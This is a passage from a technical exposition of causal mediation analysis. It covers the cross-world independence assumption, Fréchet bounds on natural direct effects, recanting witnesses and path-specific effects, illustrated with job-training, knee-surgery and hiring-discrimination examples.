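The method gives a range of answers without showing which is right, as Imai and his co-authors acknowledged in the 2014 exchange. Each analysis also covers only one kind of failure. For instance, an analysis of hidden M–Y confounding does not help if the variable called a mediator is really a confounder.

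The direction of the bias can matter more than its size, as in the lung-cancer study. Suppose asbestos exposure was more common among heavier smokers. Carriers smoke slightly more because of their genes, so among people who smoke the same amount, slightly fewer carriers would have been exposed to asbestos. This would make the direct effect look too small and the indirect effect too large. A critic of the 2012 result needs the opposite bias. Random errors in people's reports of their smoking are a better objection, because they weaken the measured link between smoking and cancer and so make part of the indirect effect look direct. When VanderWeele and colleagues allowed for as much as 75% measurement error, the share of the risk that passed through smoking rose to 12.5% for one variant and 9.2% for the other.

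## Independence between incompatible worlds

The mediation formula relies on one assumption that involves two settings of the treatment at once. In the job-training model, Y(1, m) must be independent of M(0) among people with the same motivation. This means that if everyone took the course and had the same certificate status, people who would have earned a certificate without the course would be as likely to find work as equally motivated people who would not have earned one.

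### What a trial can and cannot check

An experiment can refute an ordinary assumption about confounding. To find out whether something unmeasured affects both certificates and jobs, the ministry could run two trials. In the first, a lottery assigns places on the course, and people earn certificates or fail to, as usual. In the second, one lottery assigns places and another assigns certificates. Under the job-training model, 75% of the people who enrol and earn a certificate in the first trial find work, and so do 75% of those who win both lotteries in the second. If aptitude helped people both to pass the exam and to find work, the percentage would be higher in the first trial.

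No such comparison can test the cross-world assumption, however large the trial, because researchers never see M(0) and Y(1, m) in the same person. This is true even if they record each person's exam result before the second lottery overrides it.

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) analyses 530 infants at high risk of peanut allergy, whom a trial had randomly assigned to eat or avoid peanuts. By the age of five, 13.7% of the avoidance group had the allergy, compared with 1.9% of the other group. The mediator was whether the ratio of two antibodies, IgG4 to IgE, was above average, which suggests that the immune system is adapting to peanuts. The estimated direct effect of avoidance was 6.6 percentage points, a little over half of the 11.8-point total. Randomising the diet is enough to justify the estimate of the total effect. Interpreting the 6.6 points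 as a natural direct effect also depends on how a child's antibodies under one diet relate to the same child's response to the other diet. Randomising antibody levels too, if that were possible, would not reveal this relationship.

Naimi and colleagues, who object to natural effects partly for this reason, add that the usual estimation methods hide the problem. For the job-training data, regression gives an NDE of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16, where 0.2 is the interaction between enrolment and the certificate and 0.3 is the share of non-participants who hold the certificate. Nothing in the software's output indicates that the product 0.2 × 0.3 combines two worlds.

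### One graph, two models

Whether a graph implies the cross-world assumption depends on which counterfactual model the analyst attaches to it. For a graph with the arrows A → M, A → Y and M → Y, and no covariates, the two main models make these claims:

- The independent-errors model says that A, the pair M(0) and M(1), and the set of all four values Y(a, m) are independent of each other.
- The single-world model says that A, M(a) and Y(a, m) are independent of each other for each choice of a and m.

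The independent-errors model therefore makes Y(1, m) independent of both M(1) and M(0), whereas the single-world model makes it independent only of M(1). Research papers usually call the independent-errors model the NPSEM-IE ("nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors") and the single-world model the FFRCISTG ("finest fully randomised causally interpretable structured tree graph"). Any system that satisfies the NPSEM-IE also satisfies the FFRCISTG, but some systems satisfy only the FFRCISTG.

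Both models factorise the observed distribution along the graph and give the same formulas for total and controlled effects. Two analysts can therefore draw the same graph and agree about the result of every experiment on A and M, yet disagree about whether the data identify the natural direct effect. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) shows the difference between the models by giving each potential outcome its own node. In its drawing of the single-world model, double-headed arrows between potential outcomes from different worlds indicate that they may be dependent. The drawing of the independent-errors model has no such arrows.

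Wang and colleagues count how much the independent-errors model adds. They take a yes-or-no covariate C, treatment A and outcome Y, where C affects A and both affect Y. The potential outcomes are C itself, two values A(c) and four values Y(c, a), which makes seven yes-or-no variables. These have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. The probabilities of the combinations must add up to 1, so 127 of them are free. Each assumption reduces that number:

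| Assumption | Free dimensions |
|---|---|
| None | 127 |
| Exchangeability: A is independent of Y(0) given C, and of Y(1) given C | 123 |
| Joint exchangeability: A is independent of the pair Y(0), Y(1) given C | 121 |
| Independent errors | 19 |

The 19 dimensions consist of one for C, three for the joint distribution of A(0) and A(1), and 15 for the joint distribution of the four outcomes. Given consistency and positivity, exchangeability is enough to identify the average effect of A on Y, so independent errors impose 104 further constraints that are not needed to identify this effect. Counted the same way, the single-world model has 113 dimensions.

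The count depends only on the shape of the graph, so it also applies to a treatment, mediator and outcome. One of Wang and colleagues' example constraints, that A(1) is independent of Y(0, a), then becomes the constraint that M(1) is independent of Y(0, m). The count shows that independent errors are a far stronger assumption than "no unmeasured confounding". Wang and colleagues observe that statisticians new to causal models often consider independent errors a mild assumption, because it resembles a routine one in regression, while many of them consider "no unmeasured confounding" extremely strong.

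### A confounder that acts only across worlds

A variation on the job-training model shows how the cross-world assumption can fail when every other assumption holds. Suppose half the people in each motivation group are good at studying alone. Without the course, 60% of those who are good at it would earn the certificate and nobody else would, so the overall share is still 30%. With the course, 80% would earn it, whether or not they can study alone.

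Suppose also that the course introduces certificate holders to partner employers, who prefer people who are good at studying alone. For participants with a certificate, the probability of employment is 0.1 higher than before if they are good at studying alone and 0.1 lower if they are not. Non-participants never meet these employers, so the trait doesn't affect their job prospects.

Every figure that a survey or a trial could produce stays the same. Among participants, the trait affects employment but not certificates. Among non-participants, it affects certificates but not employment. It therefore confounds M and Y in neither group, and the controlled effects are still 0.10 and 0.30. But the people who would earn a certificate without the course are now exactly the kind of people whom the partner employers want:

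E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.50

The true NDE is 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19 and the true NIE is 0.17, whereas the mediation formula still gives 0.16 and 0.20.

A short calculation shows what determines the size of the error. For a yes-or-no mediator,

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, 0) + M(0) × {Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)}

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance. The mediation formula includes everything except the covariance, so within each covariate group,

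true value − mediation formula = Cov(M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0))

The difference Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) is the certificate's effect on someone who takes the course. In the variation, it averages 0.4 across everyone and 0.5 among the 30% who would earn a certificate even without the course, so the covariance is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.03. The formula would be correct if these two averages were equal. The NDE therefore requires less than full independence between the two worlds, but this weaker condition also involves both worlds, and no trial of A and M can check it.

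Robins and colleagues describe a river blindness treatment example with the same features. The data identify the controlled effect, and no experiment on treatment and mediator reveals any confounding, yet the mediation formula gives the wrong natural direct effect.

### Knee surgery

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, looked for a realistic example and measured how large the error could be. Their treatment is knee replacement surgery in people over 50, the mediator is whether the patient walks faster than 0.8 metres per second, and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a genetic marker that damages the knee joint from about age 50 and so slows walking. An artificial joint removes this effect. The marker also impairs healing, so carriers who have the operation are more likely to have scars, which reduce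 their quality of life.

The marker thus affects walking speed only in people who do not have surgery and, at a given walking speed, affects quality of life only in people who do. Nobody has found a gene with all these properties, but earlier research found genetic influences on both walking speed and scarring. The example assumes that scars never slow people down. If they did, the treatment would affect scarring, and scarring would affect both the mediator and the outcome, which is a different problem.

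To measure the error, Andrews and Didelez simulated a million people for each combination of parameters (327,680 combinations, according to their paper), using parameter ranges they considered clinically plausible. They assigned surgery by a fair coin and drew the marker from a normal distribution. They then compared the true natural effects with those an analyst unaware of the marker would calculate from the mediation formula.

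For a yes-or-no outcome, the error never exceeded about 0.04 in either direction, but that can be a large share of a small effect. In one of the worst cases, the true NDE was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, a relative error of almost 70%. For a quality-of-life score with baseline averages between 40 and 60, the error reached 3.3 points.

The errors were largest when the marker strongly changed how surgery and walking speed combined to affect quality of life. This follows from the covariance formula. If the marker lowered every surgical patient's score by the same amount, it would not change how walking speed affected their scores, and the formula would be correct. Andrews and Didelez prove this for their linear model. With a yes-or-no outcome, their logistic model produced errors of up to 0.02 even without such an explicit interaction, because the same change on the logistic scale can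 correspond to different changes in probability.

They also tried an extreme case that they considered implausible for knee surgery. The error for this case is −0.18 in their text but −0.10 in their table. Recalculating from the parameters in the text gives about −0.18. With those parameters, the true NDE is about −0.10 and the formula gives about +0.08, so an analyst would conclude that the direct effect of surgery was beneficial when it was harmful.

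These results cover only one way the assumption can fail, so 0.04 is not a general limit. But they suggest that moderate cross-world confounding is more likely to distort a small direct effect than to make a large one appear when there is none.

### Bounds that do not need the assumption

An analyst who accepts all the other assumptions can still calculate the range in which the natural effects must lie. For a yes-or-no outcome, the nested counterfactual is 1 when either M(0) = 0 and Y(1, 0) = 1, or M(0) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 1. Within each covariate group, the analyst can estimate from the data how common each of these four conditions is, but not how often the two conditions in each pair occur together.

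Suppose two events have probabilities p and q. They occur together with probability at most min(p, q), when the rarer event happens only alongside the other, and at least max(0, p + q − 1), when they overlap as little as possible. These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds. Applying them to both cases and adding the results gives

lower limit = Σ_m max(0, P(M=m | A=0, c) + P(Y=1 | A=1, m, c) − 1)

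upper limit = Σ_m min(P(M=m | A=0, c), P(Y=1 | A=1, m, c))

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, derived bounds of this form for the single-world model. Subtracting the employment rate without the programme gives bounds on the NDE. In the job-training model:

| | Low motivation | High motivation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
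| Lower limit for E[Y(1, M(0))] | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Mediation formula | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Upper limit for E[Y(1, M(0))] | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Employment without the programme | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Range for the NDE | −0.16 to 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.34 | −0.11 to 0.34 |

Without the cross-world assumption, even the sign of the NDE is unknown, and a larger sample would not reveal it because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. The NIE must be between 0.02 and 0.47, because the two effects add up to 0.36. If everyone enrols, the programme therefore gets at least some people into work through the certificate. Decomposing the total effect in the other order gives a total direct effect between 0.07 and 0.42 and a pure indirect effect between −0.06 and 0.29. An analyst who reported only one decomposition might therefore miss the one whose direct effect has a known sign.

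The bounds for knee surgery are wider still. In the case where the true NDE was −0.055, they run from −0.424 to 0.566. Bounds this wide allow for unrealistic populations. In the course example, reaching the upper limit among people with low motivation would require that everyone who would earn a certificate without the course would find work after the course if they held a certificate, and that none of them would find work after the course without one. The bounds show how much the precision of an estimate depends on the cross-world assumption, but the true value need not be near either limit.

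#### Whether the bounds are as narrow as possible

Bounds are "sharp" if some population that fits the data and the assumptions attains each limit, so no better calculation could narrow them. Robins and Richardson described their bounds as sharp. Breum and colleagues call them valid but "not necessarily sharp", because adding individually sharp limits does not always give a sharp total. Nabi and Benkeser repeat this qualification for a binary treatment, mediator and outcome.

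With one mediator, the bounds are sharp. The first term involves only how M(0) relates to Y(1, 0), and the second only how M(0) relates to Y(1, 1). The single-world model does not limit either relationship, so an analyst can set both to their extremes in the same population. The analyst can complete the population by making Y(1, 0) and Y(1, 1) independent given M(0), and making M(1) and the outcomes without treatment independent of everything else. This population satisfies every assumption of the single-world model and reproduces the observed data.

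Breum and colleagues were right to doubt that the Fréchet bounds are sharp for two mediators in sequence, where the terms can constrain each other. They found numerical examples in which bounds that also allowed for hidden confounding were tighter at one end than the Fréchet bounds. Dropping an assumption can never narrow the range of possible values, so the Fréchet bounds were not sharp in those cases. An analyst can calculate both sets of bounds and keep the higher of the lower limits and the lower of the upper limits.

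#### When the bounds are narrow

Covariates can narrow the bounds even when they are not needed to remove confounding. If a lottery assigned places and the ministry did not record motivation, the NDE would lie between −0.21 and 0.34. Recording motivation would raise the lower limit to −0.11, because it would rule out some of the ways certificates and jobs could be related.

The share of people who would have the mediator without treatment matters more. If nobody could earn the certificate without the course, M(0) would be 0 for everyone, and the NDE would equal the controlled direct effect without certificates, 0.10. If 5% could earn one without the course, the NDE would lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The cross-world assumption therefore matters little when the treatment is almost the only source of the mediator, as when the mediator is a substance that the body produces from a drug.

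In 2009, Arvid Sjölander published bounds that assume even less, only that the treatment is randomised. They therefore allow an unmeasured factor to affect both mediator and outcome. Breum and colleagues prove that with one mediator these bounds are always at least as wide as Robins and Richardson's. Sjölander's bounds are the safer choice for most trials, which randomise only the treatment.

### Weaker assumptions

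An analyst who wants a single number can replace cross-world independence with the assumption that treatment and mediator do not interact for any individual, meaning that each person's Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) is the same for every m. Robins and Greenland showed in 1992 that the single-world model identifies natural effects under this assumption. The NDE then equals every controlled direct effect, and a trial that randomises A and M can measure those.

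Unlike cross-world independence, this assumption can conflict with data. It fails in the job-training model, where the controlled effects differ (0.10 and 0.30). Equal controlled effects would not prove the assumption, because interactions in opposite directions can cancel across people. The assumption is also strong for yes-or-no outcomes, since it requires that nobody would need both the course and the certificate to find work.

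Andrews and Didelez describe a weaker condition, from Petersen and colleagues, that concerns only averages:

E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | M(0)=m] = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The controlled direct effect at m must be the same among people who would have that mediator value without treatment as among everyone. This condition allows the programme to help certificate holders more than others. In the variation with partner employers, it fails for m = 1, because the controlled effect is 0.30 among everyone but 0.40 among people who would earn a certificate without the course. Researchers may find this condition easier to think about than full independence, but they still cannot test it with an ordinary trial, because they cannot tell which participants would have earned a certificate without the course.

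Nabi and Benkeser take a different approach and ask what it would take to recognise those people in advance. They introduce a "susceptibility marker", a characteristic that exists before treatment and determines who would have the mediator. One of their examples is a programme that chlorinates a community's water, where the mediator is faecal contamination at the household tap and the outcome is stomach illness. The marker is a source of contamination upstream. It equals M(0) if two conditions hold:

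- a household without such a source never has contaminated water
- a household with such a source always has contaminated water if there is no chlorination

The nested counterfactual then becomes an average of ordinary controlled outcomes, none of which combines two worlds. The average uses the illness rate with chlorination and a contaminated tap for households with an upstream source, and the illness rate with chlorination and a clean tap for the others. If researchers could measure the marker, they could also check part of the argument, for example by looking for clean taps among unchlorinated households with an upstream source.

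Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers are common. Their two conditions also imply that chlorination never causes contamination, which is reasonable for water but not for a course that helps people earn certificates. The general idea still applies to the course, because E[Y(1, M(0))] requires only M(0) to be predictable. If a test beforehand showed exactly who would earn the certificate without the course, the ministry could treat the result as a baseline covariate. M(0) would then be constant among people with the same result, and so independent of everything else within that group. A less accurate test could narrow the bounds but would not remove the problem.

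### How unusual the assumption is

Pearl has defended the assumption against the charge that it is uniquely obscure. In a 2014 article, he accepts that the identification conditions are untestable, but calls them "conceptually meaningful and not substantially different from standard requirements of no confounding". Researchers who analyse observational data already rely on subject knowledge to say that no important common cause is missing. On his view, they use the same kind of knowledge to judge whether the errors of M and Y are independent.

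The defence works well for the knee example. Pearl requires the graph to include any outside factor that influences two variables. The genetic marker influences both walking speed and quality of life, so a graph without it is wrong. A researcher who measured the marker and adjusted for it would get the right answer from the mediation formula. The same is true of the ability to study alone. In both examples, cross-world independence fails because of an ordinary characteristic that somebody could measure.

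The critics are nevertheless right that these mistakes differ in whether an experiment could reveal them. If an analyst wrongly assumes that aptitude does not confound certificates and jobs, a trial that assigned certificates at random could expose the error. But if an analyst overlooks the ability to study alone, no trial of courses and certificates would contradict the graph. Wang and colleagues argue that assumptions no trial can test weaken the connection between causal inference and experiments. Researchers who regard a causal claim as a prediction about a possible experiment will want to avoid these assumptions, while those who regard it as a description of a mechanism may accept them.

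Passing the ordinary tests provides some indirect support. Suppose trials had shown that nothing confounds M and Y either with or without the treatment. Then, unless several influences happened to cancel, a characteristic that affected M(0) could not also affect Y(0, m), and one that affected Y(1, m) could not also affect M(1). Only a characteristic with the knee marker's crossed pattern could escape detection, because it would affect the mediator only without treatment and the outcome only with treatment.

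This pattern is most plausible when a treatment overrides the usual causes of the mediator and also creates new causes of the outcome. Surgery does both, because it replaces the joint and leaves a scar. A leaflet encouraging people to exercise probably does neither, since the same traits would influence how much people exercise and how healthy they are with or without it. In that case the main danger is ordinary confounding. But few studies randomise the mediator, so most researchers have to argue for both assumptions without experimental evidence.

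### Units that can run twice

Pearl says there is no direct test because nobody can rerun history to see how a person would have responded to other conditions. Robins and Greenland mentioned a case that comes close, a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which each participant returns completely to their original state between the two treatments.

Suppose a short-acting drug affects alertness partly by changing heart rate. Researchers could record a volunteer's heart rate without the drug, then give the drug and hold the heart rate at the recorded value. If nothing else about the volunteer had changed, the resulting alertness would be Y(1, M(0)). Giving the two treatments in turn without controlling the heart rate would show only Y(0) and Y(1).

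Returning the person to the same state is the difficult part. Volunteers may sleep badly before the second session, or do better because they have practised the test. If heart rate also varies by chance from day to day, the value recorded on Monday is not exactly what Thursday's would have been without the drug. Andrews and Didelez say that such a trial is rarely possible. It is impossible for the training programme, since nobody can take the course, forget it and return to the same labour market.

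A researcher can compute a natural direct effect without assuming independence across worlds in a simulation that can be rerun from the same initial state with the same random numbers. For example, the researcher can run an epidemic simulation without school closures and record how many contacts each simulated person has, then rerun it with the schools closed but give everyone the recorded number of contacts. Each person's outcome in the second run is exactly Y(1, M(0)). The average of these outcomes minus the average outcome in the first run is the natural direct effect in the simulation.

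## Confounders affected by treatment, and effects along chosen paths

An analyst cannot compute natural effects when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even if the analyst assumes independent errors and measures every such common cause. This problem did not arise in the knee surgery example because we assumed that scars never slow people down.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) discusses a trial in which a confounder affected by treatment is harder to avoid. The Job Search Intervention Study invited 1,249 randomly chosen unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The researchers expected the workshops (A) to reduce depression (Y), partly by getting people back into work (M). But the workshops may also raise people's belief in their own abilities (L), which may help them find a job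 and may improve their mental health whether or not they find one.

With L in the graph, four directed paths lead from A to Y:

- A → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → L → Y
- A → L → M → Y

L confounds the relationship between M and Y, and it also lies on paths from A to both. The natural indirect effect through M covers the two paths from A to Y that contain M, and the natural direct effect covers the other two.

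### Why measuring L is not enough

Leaving out baseline covariates for brevity, the structural equations are

L = f_L(A, ε_L)

M = f_M(A, L, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, L, M, ε_Y)

The nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)) sets A to 1 in the equation for Y, so L takes the value L(1) there. But M(0) is the mediator without treatment, which depends on L(0). Both values of L come from the same error, ε_L, so Y(1, m) and M(0) can be dependent even though ε_L, ε_M and ε_Y are independent of each other. Averaging over the possible values gives

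E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_l Σ_l' Σ_m E[Y | A=1, l, m] P(m | A=0, l') P(L(1)=l, L(0)=l')

We can estimate the first two factors from data, but not the last. It is the joint distribution of one person's L with and without treatment, and nobody observes both values for the same person.

An example with coins shows how much this matters. Suppose L is a fair coin under either treatment, M equals L with probability 0.9, and Y is 1 only if L and M are both 1. Three different equations for L fit this description:

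| What the treatment does to L | E[Y(1, M(0))] | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody's L | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces it with the result of a new toss | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Flips everybody's L | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

For Y(1, M(0)) to be 1, a person needs both L(1) = 1 and M(0) = 1. Half the population has L(1) = 1. If the treatment changes nobody's L, the people in this half also have L(0) = 1, so 90% of them have M(0) = 1, and the share of the population with Y(1, M(0)) = 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the treatment flips everybody's L, they have L(0) = 0, so only 10% of them have M(0) = 1, and the share is 0.05. If L(0) and L(1) are independent fair coin tosses, 50% of them have M(0) = 1, and the share is 0.25.

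No study of A, L, M and Y could distinguish these models. They differ only in the equation for L, and in all of them L is a fair coin whether A is 0 or 1. Any survey or experiment, even one that randomises A, L and M, would therefore have the same expected results in each model. The total effect is zero in all of them, since E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)] are both 0.45. The two coin models of an earlier section, in which a treatment changed nobody's outcome or everybody's, had the same ambiguity, but in Y rather than L.

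The mediation formula gives 0.45 whether the analyst leaves L out or treats it as a baseline covariate. An analyst using the formula would report no direct or indirect effect, which is right only if the treatment changes nobody's L.

### The controlled direct effect is still identifiable

Fixing M by intervention removes the need for L(0) and L(1) together. Under do(A=a, M=m), only L(a) matters, and the g-formula gives

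E[Y(a, m)] = Σ_l E[Y | a, l, m] P(l | a)

In the coin example, the average outcome under either treatment is 0.5 when M is set to 1 and 0 when M is set to 0. Both controlled direct effects are therefore zero in all three models.

The analyst must use L correctly. Adding confidence (L) to the job-training model shows why. The certificate is now worth more to confident people than to others, rather than more to participants than to non-participants. The employment rates below are averages over the two motivation groups.

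| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are confident | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share with a certificate, if confident | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share with a certificate, if not confident | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Employment without a certificate | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Employment with a certificate, if confident | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Employment with a certificate, if not confident | 0.55 | 0.45 |

As before, 80% of people would earn a certificate if everyone enrolled and 30% if nobody did. The employment rate would be 0.654 if everyone enrolled and 0.358 if nobody did, so the total effect is 0.296.

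Suppose the ministry gave everybody a certificate. The g-formula gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.71 with the programme and 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.53 without it, so CDE(1) is 0.18. Comparing people with the same motivation, certificate status and confidence would give only 0.10, because it leaves out the jobs people get because the programme made them more confident. The same comparison without matching on confidence would give 0.12. Most certificate holders are confident whether or not they enrolled (90% of participants and 80% of non-participants), so comparing them hides most of the programme's effect on confidence. The g-formula avoids both errors by weighting the employment rates by how common each level of confidence is among everyone who received treatment a, not just certificate holders.

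The natural direct effect remains unidentifiable, but the possible range is narrow. Between 20% and 40% of people must be confident both with and without the course, because 80% are confident with it and 40% without it. That puts E[Y(1, M(0))] between 0.446 and 0.466, and the natural direct effect between 0.088 and 0.108. For a yes-or-no L and M, the width of the range is the product of three numbers:

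- how much L changes the effect of M on Y among the treated, here 0.2
- how much L raises the probability of M without treatment, here 0.5
- how uncertain the share with L = 1 under both treatments is, here 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

The result is 0.02. In the coin example the same calculation gives 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

### Defining the effect along a chosen path

Paths through L contribute to both natural effects, so a researcher may want to study them separately. In 2001, Pearl gave a general definition of the effect along a chosen set of paths, which involves modifying every equation in the model. Each equation uses the value its parent takes in the modified model when A is 1 if the arrow from that parent is on a chosen path, and otherwise uses the value the parent would have had with A at its reference value, 0. The path-specific effect is the total effect of A in this modified model.

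For the path A → L → M → Y, the steps are:

1. The arrow A → L is chosen, so the equation for L receives A = 1 and gives L(1).
2. The arrow L → M is chosen but A → M is not, so the equation for M receives L(1) and A = 0. The result is M(0, L(1)).
3. The arrow M → Y is chosen but A → Y and L → Y are not, so the equation for Y receives M(0, L(1)), A = 0 and L(0).

The nested counterfactual is therefore

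Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1)))

where the entries in Y( ) are the values of A, L and M. Subtracting E[Y(0)] from its average gives the effect. In the training example, this is the employment gained if the course helped people only by making them confident enough to earn the certificate, while employers saw the confidence they would have had without it.

The expression contains both L(0) and L(1), so the coin argument applies. The effect could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04, and no data on these variables would narrow the range. Pearl pointed out that this kind of effect is unidentifiable even with independent errors, and left open which sets of paths have identifiable effects.

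### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, solved it. They call a variable R, other than A, a "recanting witness" if all of the following hold:

- a chosen path leads from A to R
- a chosen path leads from R to Y
- another path, which the analyst did not choose, also leads from R to Y

The name "recanting witness" compares R to a witness who changes their story, because R takes its value under treatment along one path to Y and its value without treatment along another. If there is a recanting witness, even unlimited experiments cannot identify the effect. Observational data on all the variables are enough to identify it when there is no recanting witness and the errors are independent.

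Like the coin example, the proof of the negative half starts with two models that have the same distribution of R under each treatment but different joint distributions of R across treatments. Avin and colleagues then add the paths from R to Y. The two completed models give the same results in every experiment, but the outcome that defines the path-specific effect has probability 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

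In the graph with L, the path A → L → M → Y has a recanting witness. A chosen path leads from A to L and on to Y through M, while the arrow L → Y is not chosen. The natural effects through and around M fail for the same reason. But the path A → M → Y has no such witness, because no chosen path reaches L and only one arrow leaves M. Its nested counterfactual is Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))), and its average is

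Σ_l Σ_m E[Y | A=0, l, m] P(m | A=1, l) P(l | A=0)

With baseline covariates, the analyst applies the formula within each covariate group and averages the results. In the training example, if everyone's confidence were what it would be without the course, the arrow A → M would raise the share with certificates from 0.3 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. The formula gives 0.442, so the effect along A → M → Y is 0.442 − 0.358 = 0.084.

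A recanting witness can also be further from the mediator of interest. Avin and colleagues describe the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose researchers want AZT's effect on survival with each patient's antibiotic use kept as it would be without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because the chosen paths include its direct effect on survival but not its effect through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers is answerable because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Researchers can therefore keep the headaches themselves as they would be without AZT.

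*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) relates these results to the two counterfactual models. An ordinary intervention sends the same value of A along every arrow out of A, and the single-world model is enough to identify its result when the data include every variable in the graph. The effect along A → M → Y requires sending different values along different arrows, which needs the independent-errors model, so the 0.084 still depends on a cross-world assumption. If two paths begin with the same arrow but need different values of A, as A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y can, even the independent-errors model is not enough to identify the effect.

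### Hidden common causes

The witness criterion assumes that the graph has no hidden variables. In 2013, Ilya Shpitser extended it to graphs with hidden variables by replacing the single witness with a group of variables. As Steen and Vansteelandt explain, these groups, called districts, are variables linked by hidden common causes, and the ID algorithm uses the same groups. A district is "recanting" if a chosen path goes from A directly into one of its members and on to Y, and a path that is not chosen does the same through that member or another. With independent errors, a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when the total effect is identifiable and no district is recanting.

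This rule covers two problems that seem different. If unrecorded aptitude affects both certificates and jobs, M and Y form a district. The natural direct effect uses A = 1 for Y and A = 0 for M, so the district is recanting. A confounder L that is affected by treatment causes the same conflict within a district that contains only L.

The extension also reveals effects that the usual conditions miss. Suppose the course affects certificates only by changing hours of study (L), and hours of study affect employment only through the certificate. If aptitude still affects M and Y but not L, the districts are {L} and {M, Y}. The treatment value for the indirect path now enters through L, so neither district is recanting, and

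E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_l E[Y | A=1, l] P(l | A=0)

The formula now contains hours of study instead of M. Steen and Vansteelandt are cautious about using this result. It requires L to mediate the whole effect of A on M and to share no hidden causes with M or Y, which may be as hard to defend as the assumption it replaces.

### Treating several mediators together or in order

A researcher interested mainly in M can estimate a different effect if L prevents them from identifying the effect through M. One option is to treat L and M as a single mediator and estimate the effect that passes through either. In the training example, the effect along A → Y is 0.100, and the remaining 0.196 is the joint indirect effect. This joint effect is identifiable, but it does not show how much is due to the certificate. The other option is to estimate only the effect along A → M → Y, which excludes the effect of certificates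 that people earn because the course made them more confident.

Which option is safer depends partly on what nobody has measured. If researchers randomise the treatment, Steen and Vansteelandt's analysis gives these results:

| Hidden common cause of | Joint effect through L and M | Effect along A → M → Y |
|---|---|---|
| L and M | identifiable | not identifiable |
| L and Y | not identifiable | identifiable |
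| M and Y | not identifiable | not identifiable |

Sometimes researchers want the narrower effect. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a study by Miles and colleagues of antiretroviral therapy for HIV patients in Nigeria. Toxic side effects (L) can reduce adherence to the medication (M), and both affect viral load (Y). The researchers asked how much of the treatment's effect passed through adherence for reasons other than toxicity. The answer could help show whether changing the regimen to improve adherence, without making the drugs less toxic, would increase their benefit. A patient's general health might affect both side effects and viral load, but this would not prevent identification of the effect.

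A fuller analysis turns on the arrows out of A one at a time, starting from a world in which nobody enrols:

| Arrow turned on | Resulting counterfactual | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Y(0) | 0.358 | |
| A → Y | Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))) | 0.458 | 0.100 |
| A → M | Y(1, L(0), M(1, L(0))) | 0.542 | 0.084 |
| A → L | Y(1) | 0.654 | 0.112 |

The gains are all identifiable and add up to the total effect of 0.296. As with a single mediator, their sizes depend on the order in which the arrows are turned on. If the analyst turned on A → L before A → M, A → L would contribute 0.088 and A → M would contribute 0.108, because a certificate has a larger effect once the course has made people confident.

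The final 0.112 still combines A → L → Y with A → L → M → Y, and no order separates them. The problem grows quickly with the number of mediators. With ten mediators, each affecting all later ones, there are 1,024 paths from A to Y but only 11 arrows out of A, so an identifiable decomposition of this kind has at most 11 parts.

### Permitted and forbidden routes in discrimination

Malinsky and colleagues mention that path-specific effects can be used to make automated decisions fairer. Researchers have proposed estimating and limiting the influence of gender or race along paths they consider unfair, such as a direct effect of gender on hiring or an effect of race on criminal justice outcomes through geography. Someone first has to decide which paths are unfair, and that decision can determine whether the effect can be estimated from data.

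Suppose the figures in the confidence example described hiring instead, with A = 1 for men, L an unbroken employment record and M a qualification. The gap between men and women is 0.296. With women as the reference group, the part due to forbidden paths depends on the rule about employment records:

| Rule | Forbidden paths | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may consider career breaks | A → Y | 0.100 |
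| No difference due to career breaks is acceptable | A → Y, A → L → Y, A → L → M → Y | 0.188 |
| Employers may not consider career breaks, but may require a qualification that breaks make harder to obtain | A → Y, A → L → Y | between 0.088 and 0.108 |

The last rule may be the most natural one to write into law, but it splits the paths through L, which makes L a recanting witness. The range in these data is narrow enough that a regulator could probably act on it, but it might not be if career breaks and qualifications interacted more strongly.

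Regulators may also want to check the effect within a particular group. Malinsky and colleagues show that this effect can be unidentifiable even when the effect in the whole population is identifiable. For example, the effect among applicants with the same interview score would be unidentifiable if the score, like the adviser's rating in an earlier example, were a common effect of an unrecorded cause of qualifications and an unrecorded cause of hiring.

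### Assumptions that restore identification

In a linear model without interactions, the difficulty disappears. Suppose that

L = θA + ε_L

M = αA + κL + ε_M

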